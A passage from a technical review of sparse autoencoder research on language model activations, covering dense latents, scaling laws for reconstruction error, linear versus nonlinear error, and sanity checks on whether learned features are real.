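On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the path cut the number of dense latents by up to 84 percent, with both a BatchTopK SAE (which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens) and a Matryoshka SAE. The remaining latents did better at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a known concept, and at targeted changes to such concepts. Deng and colleagues compared SAEs at equal L0, but the SAE with the path also has 24 extra numbers per token, so a gain in reconstruction alone would be weak evidence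 for the path. The gain in probing is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the sparse latents themselves improved once the path could carry the dense activity.

The absorbed component closely matches the top principal components and certain outlier dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that only one opposed pair of dense latents lies along the first principal component and that little of the others lies in the top five. The two findings are compatible if most dense latents lie among, say, the sixth to the twenty-fourth components. Absorbing 24 dimensions reduced the number of dense latents in layer 12 by 84 percent, which implies that most of them represent a small subspace.

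Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a similar design by a different method. Working on the same layer, they selected latents by their estimated effect on the next-token loss, retrained the SAE around them seven times, and ended with a core of 197. In their main version, the core was exempt from the limit on active latents. They lowered the limit for the other latents in proportion to the core's share of the dictionary, but with 65,000 latents this only reduced it from 320 to 319. Comparisons with ordinary SAEs at the same nominal limit therefore favour their design, because the core's latents are almost entirely additional. For a like-for-like comparison, they also tested a version with a sparse core.

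### How much ablation exaggerates

Deng and colleagues call the absorbed component a computational scaffold because the model fails without it. Removing it multiplied the next-token cross-entropy by 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same subspace, multiplied it by 2.8. Removing the 787 sparse latents best aligned with the component multiplied it by 2.9.

Cross-entropy is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens gives 12.4 nats, and a model of this size usually scores between two and three nats on web text. A 7.5-fold increase brings that to 15 to 22 nats, which is worse than uniform guessing. A model that had only lost information could still predict common words and stay below 12.4 nats. To score higher, it has to be confidently wrong, so a large part of the 7.5-fold increase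 probably reflects malfunction in the later layers rather than the loss of the component's information about the text. The 2.8-fold increase gives 6 to 8 nats, which lost information could explain.

Normalisation or the component's average value can cause such a malfunction. In the example with 20 active features and a background of 100, deleting the background shrinks the activation's squared length from 120 to 20, so the next RMSNorm scales what remains to 2.4 times its usual size. If the component's average is large, setting the component to zero moves every activation to a region where the model has never operated, even though a constant carries no information about the text.

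Mingjie Sun and colleagues demonstrated the second effect in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). Massive activations are single coordinates with values thousands of times the typical size, found on a few tokens such as the first one in the text. Setting a handful of them to zero in Llama 2 7B ruined the model's performance, but setting them to their average values left it almost unchanged. Performance therefore depends on these values being present, but very little on how they vary. Massive activations can also dominate an SAE's squared error, which is a good reason to leave out the beginning-of-text token, as Vafaii and colleagues do.

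Outlier dimensions are related, but they are large on many tokens. Tim Dettmers and colleagues found in 2022 that large transformers have a few coordinates with values up to 20 times those of the rest. Zeroing at most seven of these raised perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, by 600 to 1,000 percent, while zeroing as many random coordinates barely changed it. It is odd that the outliers line up with single coordinates, since a transformer could store the same information in a rotated space. A likely reason is that Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts each coordinate separately.

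Removing either the learned component or the principal components should shorten the activations by a similar amount, so shorter vectors alone do not explain why the learned component mattered so much more. The learned path may read along slightly different directions from those it writes to, in which case subtracting its output also distorts the rest of the activation. It may also carry the average value, which PCA normally sets aside. Or the small difference between the two subspaces may contain something that later layers depend on, despite its low variance. Replacing the component with its average, or with its value from another token, would help distinguish these explanations.

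The topic experiment is closer to a test of content. A classifier identified the subject of exam questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, with 98.7 percent accuracy. Ablating 2,048 sparse latents associated with the topics left this accuracy virtually unchanged, whereas removing the dense component reduced it to chance. If the classifier was refitted after the dense component was removed, the remaining 2,280 dimensions contained no topic information it could use. Otherwise, it may have failed because the removal shifted its inputs away from those it was fitted on. The result for the sparse latents holds in either case. Someone who used an SAE to delete a topic from the activations could have removed 2,048 latents and still left the topic almost as easy to identify as before.

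## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Widening an SAE's dictionary reduces its reconstruction error, but each increase in width helps less. Researchers have tried to tell whether the remaining error comes from unlearned features or background noise by studying how it changes with width and how much of it they can predict.

### A floor above zero

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They fitted the normalised squared error, which is the FVU, with a formula in the number of latents n and the number active per token k:

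L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

For fixed k, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the second does not depend on n. With k = 32, the formula is roughly 1.49 · n^−0.163 + 0.20.

| Latents, with k = 32 | Falling term | Constant term | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
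| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Halving the part of the FVU that falls as latents are added takes about 71 times as many latents, so reducing the FVU from 0.30 to 0.25 would require more than a billion. Allowing more active latents lowers the constant term only slightly, to 0.19 at k = 64. The formula applies only when k is small compared with d.

The constant is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained an SAE wide enough to reach it, and its value depends on the curve chosen. The same paper's fit of error against training compute levels off at 0.09. The two fits may use different values of k, but the difference between their constants is still a reason to be cautious about the exact number. The evidence for some constant is stronger, because including one made the fits substantially more accurate.

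Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor on the reconstruction error, because an SAE with a latent for every activation would reconstruct everything perfectly. They hypothesize that activations contain a spectrum of components, from highly structured ones to Gaussian noise. To see how noise behaves, they trained SAEs with k = 32 on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors. The error fell as a power of the number of latents, with an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2 activations of similar dimension. Doubling the number of latents cut the error by under 3 percent on noise and 16 percent on GPT-2 activations.

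A rough calculation explains the low exponent. Among n random directions, the one that best matches a noise vector captures about (2 ln n)/d of its squared length, by the same reasoning as for the largest false score. Repeating this k times leaves a fraction of about n^(−2k/d). For k = 32 and d = 768, the exponent is −0.08, and the trained SAEs achieved half of that. In Gemma 2 9B, where d is 3,584, the estimate for 60 active latents is −0.03, so a 64-fold increase in width would reduce the error on pure noise by only about 13 percent. In a large model, the error from noise would therefore look like a floor over any practical range of widths, though it would still fall slowly. The experiment shows that noise could produce the bend in the curve, but so could other hard-to-compress structure.

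### Predicting the error

Engels and colleagues examined the error token by token in 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar public collection for Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

For most SAEs, a linear function of the activation, a·x, explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variance in the squared error, though it explained less in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length, the number of active latents or the model's loss, did much worse. In the earliest layers, the token's identity predicted the error better than the activation did. Wider SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones. Multiplying a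 small SAE's squared error by a single constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error on the same token, although the prediction got worse as the difference in size grew. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that SAEs also often have larger errors on prompts unlike the model's training data.

Engels and colleagues then predicted the error itself, direction included, by fitting a d × d matrix B so that Bx was as close as possible to x − x̂. This explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, with lower values for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. The remainder,

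x − x̂ − Bx,

is what they call nonlinear error. It is the part of the activation that neither the SAE nor a linear map of the activation can supply.

Engels and colleagues found that in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew at a fixed L0. It shrank somewhat with width in the other layers they tested, where fewer SAEs were available. For layer 20 with about 60 active latents, they fitted the total FVU as 0.186 + 2.708 · W^−0.317, where W is the number of latents, and the nonlinear part as a constant 0.122. The fitted total falls from 0.31 at 16,000 latents to 0.22 at a million. If both trends continued indefinitely, the total would approach 0.186, of which 0.122 would be nonlinear and 0.064 linear.

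### Three sources of error

Engels and colleagues interpret these numbers through the three sources of error described earlier. For an SAE that has learned the m most common features, with estimated directions ŷᵢ and strengths ŵᵢ, the error is

x − x̂ = Dense(x) + Σᵢ≤ₘ (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ) + Σᵢ>ₘ wᵢyᵢ.

The middle sum is the error that the SAE introduces, and the last sum is the unlearned features.

If an unlearned feature is perpendicular to everything else, its contribution is (yᵢ·x)yᵢ, an exactly linear function of x, so B can reproduce it. B can also reproduce dense activity that occupies its own subspace. The error the SAE introduces depends on which latents switch on, so Engels and colleagues assume no linear map can predict it. They therefore suggest the linear error comes mostly from unlearned features and dense activity, and the nonlinear error mostly from the SAE. On this reading, the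 error that disappears as layer 20's SAEs grow comes from unlearned features, the persistent 0.064 comes from dense activity, and the flat 0.122 is introduced by the SAE.

They note that the split is exact only if the unlearned features and the dense activity lie in a subspace perpendicular to the learned features. Otherwise, the nonlinear error is an upper limit on the error the SAE introduces.

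The model also explains why the size of the error is predictable. As shown earlier, the squared length of a sum of perpendicular features is exactly linear in x if each feature is either off or at a fixed strength. If a feature's strength w varies, w² is no longer linear in w, but the two still rise together. For a rarely active feature whose strength is uniform between 0 and 1 when it is on, the best straight line explains 94 percent of the variance in w². If the strength is exponentially distributed instead, the line explains 75 percent. These percentages stay the same for a sum of independent features with the same distribution, and they are close to what Engels and colleagues measured.

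Features that are only nearly perpendicular add small cross terms to the squared length. With 20 features active at strength 1 in 2,304 dimensions, random overlaps add less than 2 percent to the variance of the squared length. The larger problem is that a single vector a, with only d numbers, must have the right dot product with every feature's direction. For m equally common features in random directions, the best linear prediction explains about d/m of the variance in how many are active, or 14 percent for the earlier example of 16,384 features. So if the squared length is predicted well, either a smaller set of features dominates or the directions are not random.

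Learned dictionaries differ from random ones in this respect. Engels and colleagues fitted a probe to predict the squared length of an SAE's reconstructions, which are built from known features. When the SAE had 131,000 latents, the probe's dot product with each latent's direction was close to that latent's average activation, as the theory for perpendicular features predicts.

### Do the two parts differ?

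Engels and colleagues tested in several ways whether the split separates different kinds of error. The length of the nonlinear part was notably harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear part, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features. They also took an SAE with 16,000 latents, whose error divided about equally between the two parts, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear part reached an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on automatic interpretability.

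These differences go in the expected direction but are modest. We would expect a larger gap if the nonlinear part contained no sparse structure. By the rough formula for noise, an SAE with 16,000 latents, 60 of them active, would leave about three-quarters of the variance unexplained for an evenly spread Gaussian in 3,584 dimensions. If the new SAEs were of similar size and sparsity, an FVU of 0.59 means the nonlinear error has considerable structure of some kind.

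The model's predictions depend on both the linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE's error. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error and measured how much of the lost cross-entropy this restored. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps helping slightly more. The nonlinear error could still come from the SAE itself, since adding it back corrects the SAE's mistakes.

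Engels and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether the method could measure the sources separately. The data were a real SAE's reconstructions, so they knew every feature and its strength. They masked some latents to imitate unlearned features, added Gaussian noise to the data to imitate Dense(x), and added separate noise to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error. The correlations with the estimates across different amounts of noise were as follows.

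| Added noise | Correlation with estimated Dense(x) | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| In the data | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| In the SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method evidently responds to the right kind of noise, but a correlation does not show that its estimates are the right size. Noise added to the output is also unrelated to the data by construction, whereas a real SAE's errors depend on which features are present.

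### A better encoder makes little difference

If the SAE introduces much of the error, its one-pass encoder is a plausible cause. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, but kept the learned directions and allowed each token the same number of active latents.

Pursuit lowered the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The researchers suspect that it mostly corrects easy, linear errors such as shrinkage. So, at least for these dictionaries, errors in the estimated feature strengths are not the main source of the nonlinear error.

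The experiment leaves open how much the encoder matters during training. The dictionary had been learned with a one-pass encoder, and gradient pursuit could not change its directions. In the synthetic data of Nelson and colleagues, a five-step encoder nearly eliminated the error, but it was trained together with the dictionary. Gradient pursuit also would not fix wrong directions or a limit on active latents that is too low for the token.

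Engels and colleagues had more success using SAEs from earlier in the model. The stream at layer 19 has its own SAE, as do the attention and MLP outputs that turn it into the stream at layer 20. Reconstructions from these SAEs predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the layer 20 SAE's nonlinear error and up to about 10 percent of its total error, so they contain some of the information that the layer 20 SAE misses.

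### What linear predictability shows

A linear map can predict dense activity in a few directions as easily as it can predict an unlearned feature. The 15 to 72 percent in the earlier experiment therefore does not estimate how much of the error consists of features that a larger SAE would learn.

A short calculation shows what it does measure. The decoder is a linear map fitted by least squares, so in a fully trained SAE the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction. (The reconstruction is then necessarily shorter than the activation, by about 11 percent when the FVU is 0.2. The 10 percent shortfall in Gemma Scope need not be shrinkage.) Consider one axis of activation space along which the activations have variance v, and suppose the SAE misses a fraction f of it. If errors along different axes are unrelated, the best linear prediction of the error is f times the activation's coordinate.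 The error's total variance fv then splits into

f²v (linear) and f(1 − f)v (nonlinear).

An axis that the SAE ignores completely has f = 1 and contributes purely linear error, whether it contains sparse features, a dense signal or Gaussian noise. Linear predictability shows that the SAE neglects some directions more than others, but it doesn't show what those directions contain. Data from Engels and colleagues support the claim that the neglect is uneven. If f were the same everywhere, Bx would be parallel to x, but the cosine between the two was only about 0.5.

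The calculation also explains why one of Engels and colleagues' tests failed. They repeated their synthetic check with sums of random vectors, about 100 active at a time out of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions, and imitated an SAE by leaving some of the vectors out. Only unlearned features were missing, so the nonlinear error should have been zero. Instead, as they left out more vectors, the unexplained variance followed a parabola that peaked in the middle. They attribute the failure to random vectors lacking the structure of real features. Because random vectors spread evenly over all axes, every axis has the same f, and f(1 − f) is a parabola that peaks at one-half. With a fifth of the variance missing, f(1 − f) is 0.16, so four-fifths of an error that consists only of unlearned features would count as nonlinear.

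Real activations are less even than that, but the same arithmetic can produce the flat line in layer 20 if the SAE's whole error lies in directions that hold 51 percent of the variance and it misses the same fraction f of each. The 51 percent figure comes from matching the nonlinear error at 16,000 latents. The rest of the table follows from the fitted total.

| Latents | Total FVU, from the fit | Fraction f missed | Nonlinear part |
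|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.311 | 0.61 | 0.122 |
| 131,000 | 0.251 | 0.49 | 0.128 |
| 1 million | 0.219 | 0.43 | 0.125 |
| No limit | 0.186 | 0.36 | 0.118 |

The nonlinear error hardly changes as f passes one-half, even though this account includes no component of constant size. Some linear error becomes nonlinear while the total error shrinks, and the two effects nearly cancel. This fits a measurement by Engels and colleagues, in which the SAE's reconstruction explained half of the variance in the nonlinear error. In the calculation, that share equals f, so the nonlinear error would lie mainly in directions that the SAE gets about half right.

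The SAE may still introduce error of its own. But a constant nonlinear part is weak evidence for a constant ingredient, and unlearned features may account for some of that part. The 0.064 of persistent linear error cannot be used to estimate dense activity either, because unlearned features that share the dense activity's directions would look the same. Retraining with a separate linear path, as Deng and colleagues did with 24 dimensions, is more informative about dense activity because the path can capture that activity separately.

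*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats the split between linear and nonlinear error, comparing SAEs trained only on Gemma 2 9B's activations on clinical text with the general-purpose ones in Gemma Scope. The specialised SAEs left less error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. *Resurrecting the Salmon* concludes from this that they captured the linear structure that Gemma Scope misses. But a lower f reduces both the error and its linear share, so any SAE that reconstructs better would tend to show the same pattern.

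*ReSAE* (2026) subtracts a linearly predictable component from the activations of the small language model Pythia 1.4B and trains SAEs on what is left. These SAEs explain less of the original variance than ordinary ones (78 to 86 percent, compared with 82 to 90), but they preserve the model's predictions better when they replace several layers at once.

### Features that wider SAEs may never learn

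The scaling law and the three-part decomposition leave open how many features a wider SAE learns. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses synthetic data with 3,200 known features to test the assumption that an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features. When some features were more common than others, the SAEs learned the common ones first, but far fewer than m. The best of the four SAE types recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained 67 percent of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE recovered nearly all 3,200. So even when an SAE has plenty of latents, the part of its error that comes from unlearned features can be large.

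Surplus latents may instead go to features that take up more than one dimension. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training as dividing N latents among features. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, each needs one latent, and it is best to cover the N most common features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the error falls as N^−α and no latents are wasted.

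A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface, such as the circle for days of the week. Extra latents can cover it in smaller and smaller pieces, each reducing the loss a little. Suppose the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β with the number of latents n assigned to it. When β is smaller than α, adding latents to common manifolds reduces the loss more than learning rare features does. The total loss then falls as N^−β, while the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For β = 0.16 and α = 0.5, an SAE ten times wider would learn about six times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold among many ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

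We cannot tell from the error curve which case applies, because its exponent equals the smaller of α and β. An exponent of 0.16, as in GPT-4, could mean that the SAE is steadily finding rarer features or that it is splitting common ones among more latents. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open for real models. More encouragingly, they found that when the points on their toy manifolds varied in distance from the origin, as the strength of a real feature might vary, extra latents soon stopped helping and the SAEs did not split the manifold.

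### Curvature as an explanation of the floor

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) attributes the floor on reconstruction error to curvature. A sparse code with k active latents can only reach points in a flat subspace of k dimensions. A curved surface deviates from any flat approximation by an amount proportional to its curvature times the squared distance from where the two touch, and this gap becomes reconstruction error.

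When the scaling law was refitted separately for each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, the benefit of extra latents varied considerably between layers. About five-sixths of the way through the models, the scaling exponent was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's, but it was lower in the middle and final layers. A measure of curvature predicted the exponent well in both models. For whole blocks of layers left out of the fit, curvature and intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which activations vary locally) predicted the exponent better than any smooth function of depth.

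The evidence on the floor itself is weaker. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to fit a power law plus a constant. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at three layers in each model, and in both models the layers with higher curvature and dimension had higher floors. Three layers would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six in a single model, and one time in 36 in both. The wider SAEs also had different training budgets, so the fitted floors describe these SAEs and may differ from what longer training would reach.

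To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces, choosing the two properties independently. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast reconstruction error fell with SAE width, and curvature explained 9 percent. For the error at the largest width, curvature explained 51 percent and dimension 23 percent. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, but this was an easy test because they had 32 active latents for at most 16 dimensions.

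The curvature measure used on Gemma could also rise because of sparse features. Zaher and colleagues take an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and calculate how much of their variance a few principal directions miss. They repeat this with 200 neighbours and use the increase as the measure. On a curved surface, the wider neighbourhood is less flat, so the principal directions miss more of the variance. But if activations are sums of sparse features, the wider neighbourhood also includes tokens with other features active, which could raise the measure without any curvature. A layer with many rare features might then have a high score and a slowly falling error because of those features alone.

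Adding enough latents can also make the error from curvature alone arbitrarily small. On a circle, 24 evenly spaced latents with one active at a time leave an average of 0.6 percent of the squared length unexplained, and doubling the number of latents divides this by four. Surfaces with more dimensions need far more latents for the same accuracy, so the error can fall very slowly. Zaher and colleagues therefore claim only that added width reduces this error slowly over the widths available, and say that showing a true limit would require SAEs of many more widths at every layer.

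## Tests of whether the separated features are real

Reconstruction error measures what an SAE misses, but not whether the latents it uses correspond to anything in the model. To check that, researchers can test whether the method finds little when there is no signal, finds the same signals when run twice, and produces output that makes later tasks easier.

### Transformers with random weights

A transformer with random weights has no learned features for an SAE to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such transformers to test SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*). Working with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained TopK SAEs on each trained model, on the same model before any training, and on copies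 in which they replaced the trained weights with Gaussian random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh Gaussian noise in place of every token's embedding.

They scored the latents' interpretability automatically, as in the earlier work on dense latents. In this version, a language model used a latent's description to judge whether the latent fires on highlighted tokens, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

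Latents from random transformers had interpretability scores nearly as high as those from trained ones in many settings, while the control stayed near chance. Random transformers scored lower in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones. The scores were also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only four active latents per token and twice as many latents as dimensions reconstructed activations much worse but had similar scores.

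The activations of a random transformer still contain signal. Its input is ordinary text, each token has its own embedding, and the residual stream carries that embedding through every layer. The activations therefore have a sparse description, since exactly one of about 50,000 vocabulary items is present at each position. In an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent fired on "trainers" and another on "papers". Such latents are easy to describe accurately. The SAE for this model had about 262,000 latents, enough for several per vocabulary item. The SAE for the smallest model had about 33,000, fewer than one per vocabulary item, which may be one reason the random version of that model scored worse.

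Heap and colleagues suggest two ways that sparse structure could arise in a random network's activations. First, the network may inherit it from the input. If x = Yw plus noise, where w is sparse, then multiplying x by a random matrix W gives WYw plus noise, which is a sparse combination of the same features along new directions. Second, the random network may create sparse structure itself. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian vectors through a random two-layer network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs were sums of sparse features. Only the second explanation would make the latents false positives, and Heap and colleagues leave open which one dominates in transformers.

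Trained and random models did differ in how many distinct tokens a latent responds to. If pₜ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token t, the entropy −Σ pₜ log pₜ is zero for a latent that fires on one token and grows as its activity spreads. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, and some latents had both high entropy and a good description. In random models it stayed low, and latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions. A good interpretability score therefore can't show that a latent reflects something the model learned, but it is better evidence when the latent responds to many different tokens.

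The control is less informative than it looks, because the score would have been near chance even if the trained model had responded to the noise with activity it normally uses for real concepts. Fresh noise replaced every embedding, so the activations had no statistical relation to the words, and no description of the text could have predicted them.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained transformer, Gemma 2 2B, and randomises part of the SAE. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values, and another does the same to the encoder directions. A third uses a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

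On a similar interpretability test, where guessing scores 0.5, latents from a fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and those from the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88. *Sanity Checks* argues that a soft-frozen SAE almost certainly doesn't contain the model's own feature directions, so a high score on this test doesn't establish that the features are real.

The constraint still leaves the latents a lot of room to learn. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, which training can point in any perpendicular direction. Each latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder, which determines when a latent fires, also trains freely, so it is not very surprising that these latents are interpretable.

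The frozen encoder is a stricter baseline for interpretability because its random directions determine which tokens activate each latent. About 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7. Trained latents clearly do better, but random directions evidently look meaningful fairly often. A trained model already gives similar contexts similar activations, so the contexts that score highest along almost any direction may have something in common.

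### Noise as input

Another experiment keeps the trained weights and randomizes the input instead. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave 1.3 million images of Gaussian noise to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on the activations at each layer. They then used 50,000 real photographs to find what the latents responded to.

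A latent counted as interpretable if the labels of its 16 most activating photographs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between their embeddings. It counted as steerable if adding its direction to the activations changed the model's top label to the latent's own label for all 32 unrelated images tested. Many latents at many layers passed the first test. Fewer passed the second, mostly in early and middle layers.

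The SAE may invent features whatever it is trained on, or the model may respond to noise along directions it uses for real concepts. The photographs cannot distinguish these explanations, because a randomly chosen direction might also have similar photographs at the top of its list. *Sanity Checks* includes a comparison of this kind on the same CLIP architecture, using untrained SAEs. Some trained latents showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many did not.

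Steering is better evidence for the second reading. A large enough push along almost any direction might give all 32 images the same label, so whether the label matches the photographs matters more than whether all the images share it. A match means that the direction has a consistent role in how the model responds to photographs and in what it outputs. Noise images contain no information about that role, so the role must come from the trained weights. It is still unclear how many random directions would pass the same test.

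Suresh and colleagues also trained noise SAEs with different seeds and settings. The SAEs shared 35 percent of their concepts in the first three layers, 14 percent around layers 5 and 6, and 25 percent in deeper layers. Some concepts are therefore stable, but most depend on how the SAE was trained.

In a second experiment, Suresh and colleagues applied SAEs trained on ordinary images and text to the model's activations on scrambled inputs. Shuffling small patches of an image activated up to 38 more latents on average, and shuffling the words of a text activated up to 81 more, with the largest increases in the middle layers. They conclude that the model uses more concepts as its input becomes less coherent.

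The count could also rise because the SAE fits unfamiliar activations badly. In the earlier example, adding an unstructured background of squared length 100 pushed the readings of about 70 absent features per token above a fixed threshold. Scrambled input may affect an SAE trained on normal text in a similar way. If so, the extra latents are false positives, and the model is not using any extra concepts.

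The follow-up, *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a small GPT-2 model trained only on clean children's stories. The model processed text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how words split into tokens. With a typo in every word, the number of active latents at layer 6 rose by nearly 30 percent. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5 percent of words lowered accuracy on MMLU questions from 66.7 to 51.0 percent, and the number of active latents grew with the share of typos.

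*At the Edge of Understanding* calls the extra latents spurious concepts, but its method requires only that unusual activations take more latents to describe. The method combines the reconstruction error with the strengths of the active latents, weighted by how rarely each one fires, into a score for how unfamiliar a prompt is to the model. The score can be useful even if none of the latents is a real feature. Adding Gaussian noise of matching size to ordinary activations would show how much of the increase in active latents an SAE produces without any change in concepts.

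Suresh and colleagues also used the latents active on a source article to predict how much the model Gemma 2B-IT would invent when summarising it, and explained about 27 percent of the variance. Turning off ten latents lowered the average hallucination score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. That drop is hard to interpret without a comparison that turns off ten other latents. The researchers chose these summaries for their high scores, so almost any change that led the model to write new ones would probably have lowered the average.

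### Agreement between training runs

If latents were accidents of training, two SAEs with different random starting weights would have little in common. Wang and colleagues measure agreement by pairing each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other and averaging the cosines,

Stab(D, D′) = max over pairings P of (1/m) Σᵢ dᵢ · d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎,

where dᵢ and d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎ are the paired unit directions. They trained ten SAEs of each type on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time. Their own design, the ordered SAE, extends the Matryoshka idea by training every initial segment of the list of latents to reconstruct the activation, so that the most useful latents come first.

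| SAE type | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the true dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Random directions would score roughly 0.25 by this measure. The ordinary SAEs match one another more closely than they match the true directions, so different runs learn some of the same wrong directions. If two runs each had a cosine of c with the true direction and their errors were independent, their cosine with each other would be about c². This predicts 0.81² = 0.66 for the ordered SAEs, which matches the measured value, but only 0.23 for the ordinary ones, which measured 0.57. A bias in the training objective, such as the one that causes feature absorption, can cause every run to make the same errors.

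In language models, SAEs trained from different seeds learn only some of the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B and found that they shared only about 30 percent of their latents. This is still much more than chance, because the closest of 131,000 random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with a given latent.

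The shared latents are probably the ones that matter most for reconstruction. On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues found that ordered SAEs agreed better than Matryoshka SAEs on the first thousand or so of their 4,096 latents and worse on the rest, where each latent contributes less. They saw a similar pattern on Pythia 70M with two training corpora.

The other 70 percent need not be noise. Two SAEs can divide the same curved feature into different pieces, or choose different axes within the same dense subspace, as the earlier work on dense latents found. *At the Edge of Understanding* cites evidence that the latents of different runs span consistent subspaces even though the individual latents differ. If a latent does not appear in a second run, the data and training objective did not determine its direction, but the activity it describes may still be real. Agreement between subspaces is therefore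 the better test of whether the activity is signal.

### The same noun with an adjective

Repeatability also matters within a single SAE. If a set of active latents describes a shovel, most of them should remain active when the shovel is yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with sentences such as "This is a shovel", to which they added up to five compatible adjectives. They recorded the latents active on the noun itself and calculated the lost share,

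R = |F₀ \ Fₖ| / |F₀|,

where F₀ is the set of latents active without adjectives and Fₖ the set active with k adjectives. F₀ \ Fₖ contains the latents that are in the first set but not in the second.

Across 200 such sequences and models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the noun typically lost between 20 and 60 percent of its latents. The loss grew with each adjective and often with depth. On synthetic data with independent features, by contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs kept nearly all the latents of each feature when two features appeared together. (TopK SAEs can't pass this test in general, because a newly active latent has to displace another.)

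Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers of Gemma 3 270M to investigate the lost latents. They found that in the middle of the model, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active there, usually on the noun. At the layer where these latents disappeared, about 80 percent of them had values near zero before the activation function, so their signal had faded and the model had not written a strong opposing signal.

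Interference could explain some of the losses. In the example with 20 active features and a background of 100, suppose a feature has strength 0.8 and its latent switches on above 0.6. False readings have a standard deviation of 0.23, so changing everything else would push the latent below its threshold about one time in five. That rate is only at the low end of the measured range, and Bolik and colleagues also doubt that interference alone explains the losses. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed similar losses.

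The model's representation may also have changed because the context did. In "This is a yellow shovel" the noun no longer follows "a", and later layers combine the noun with its adjective, so a latent that tracked the old context should switch off. Counting every active latent equally also exaggerates the instability, because a latent just above its threshold counts as much as the strongest one. Weighting each latent by its strength would show how much of the activation is unstable. The experiment still shows that active latents don't all represent properties that stay with an object.

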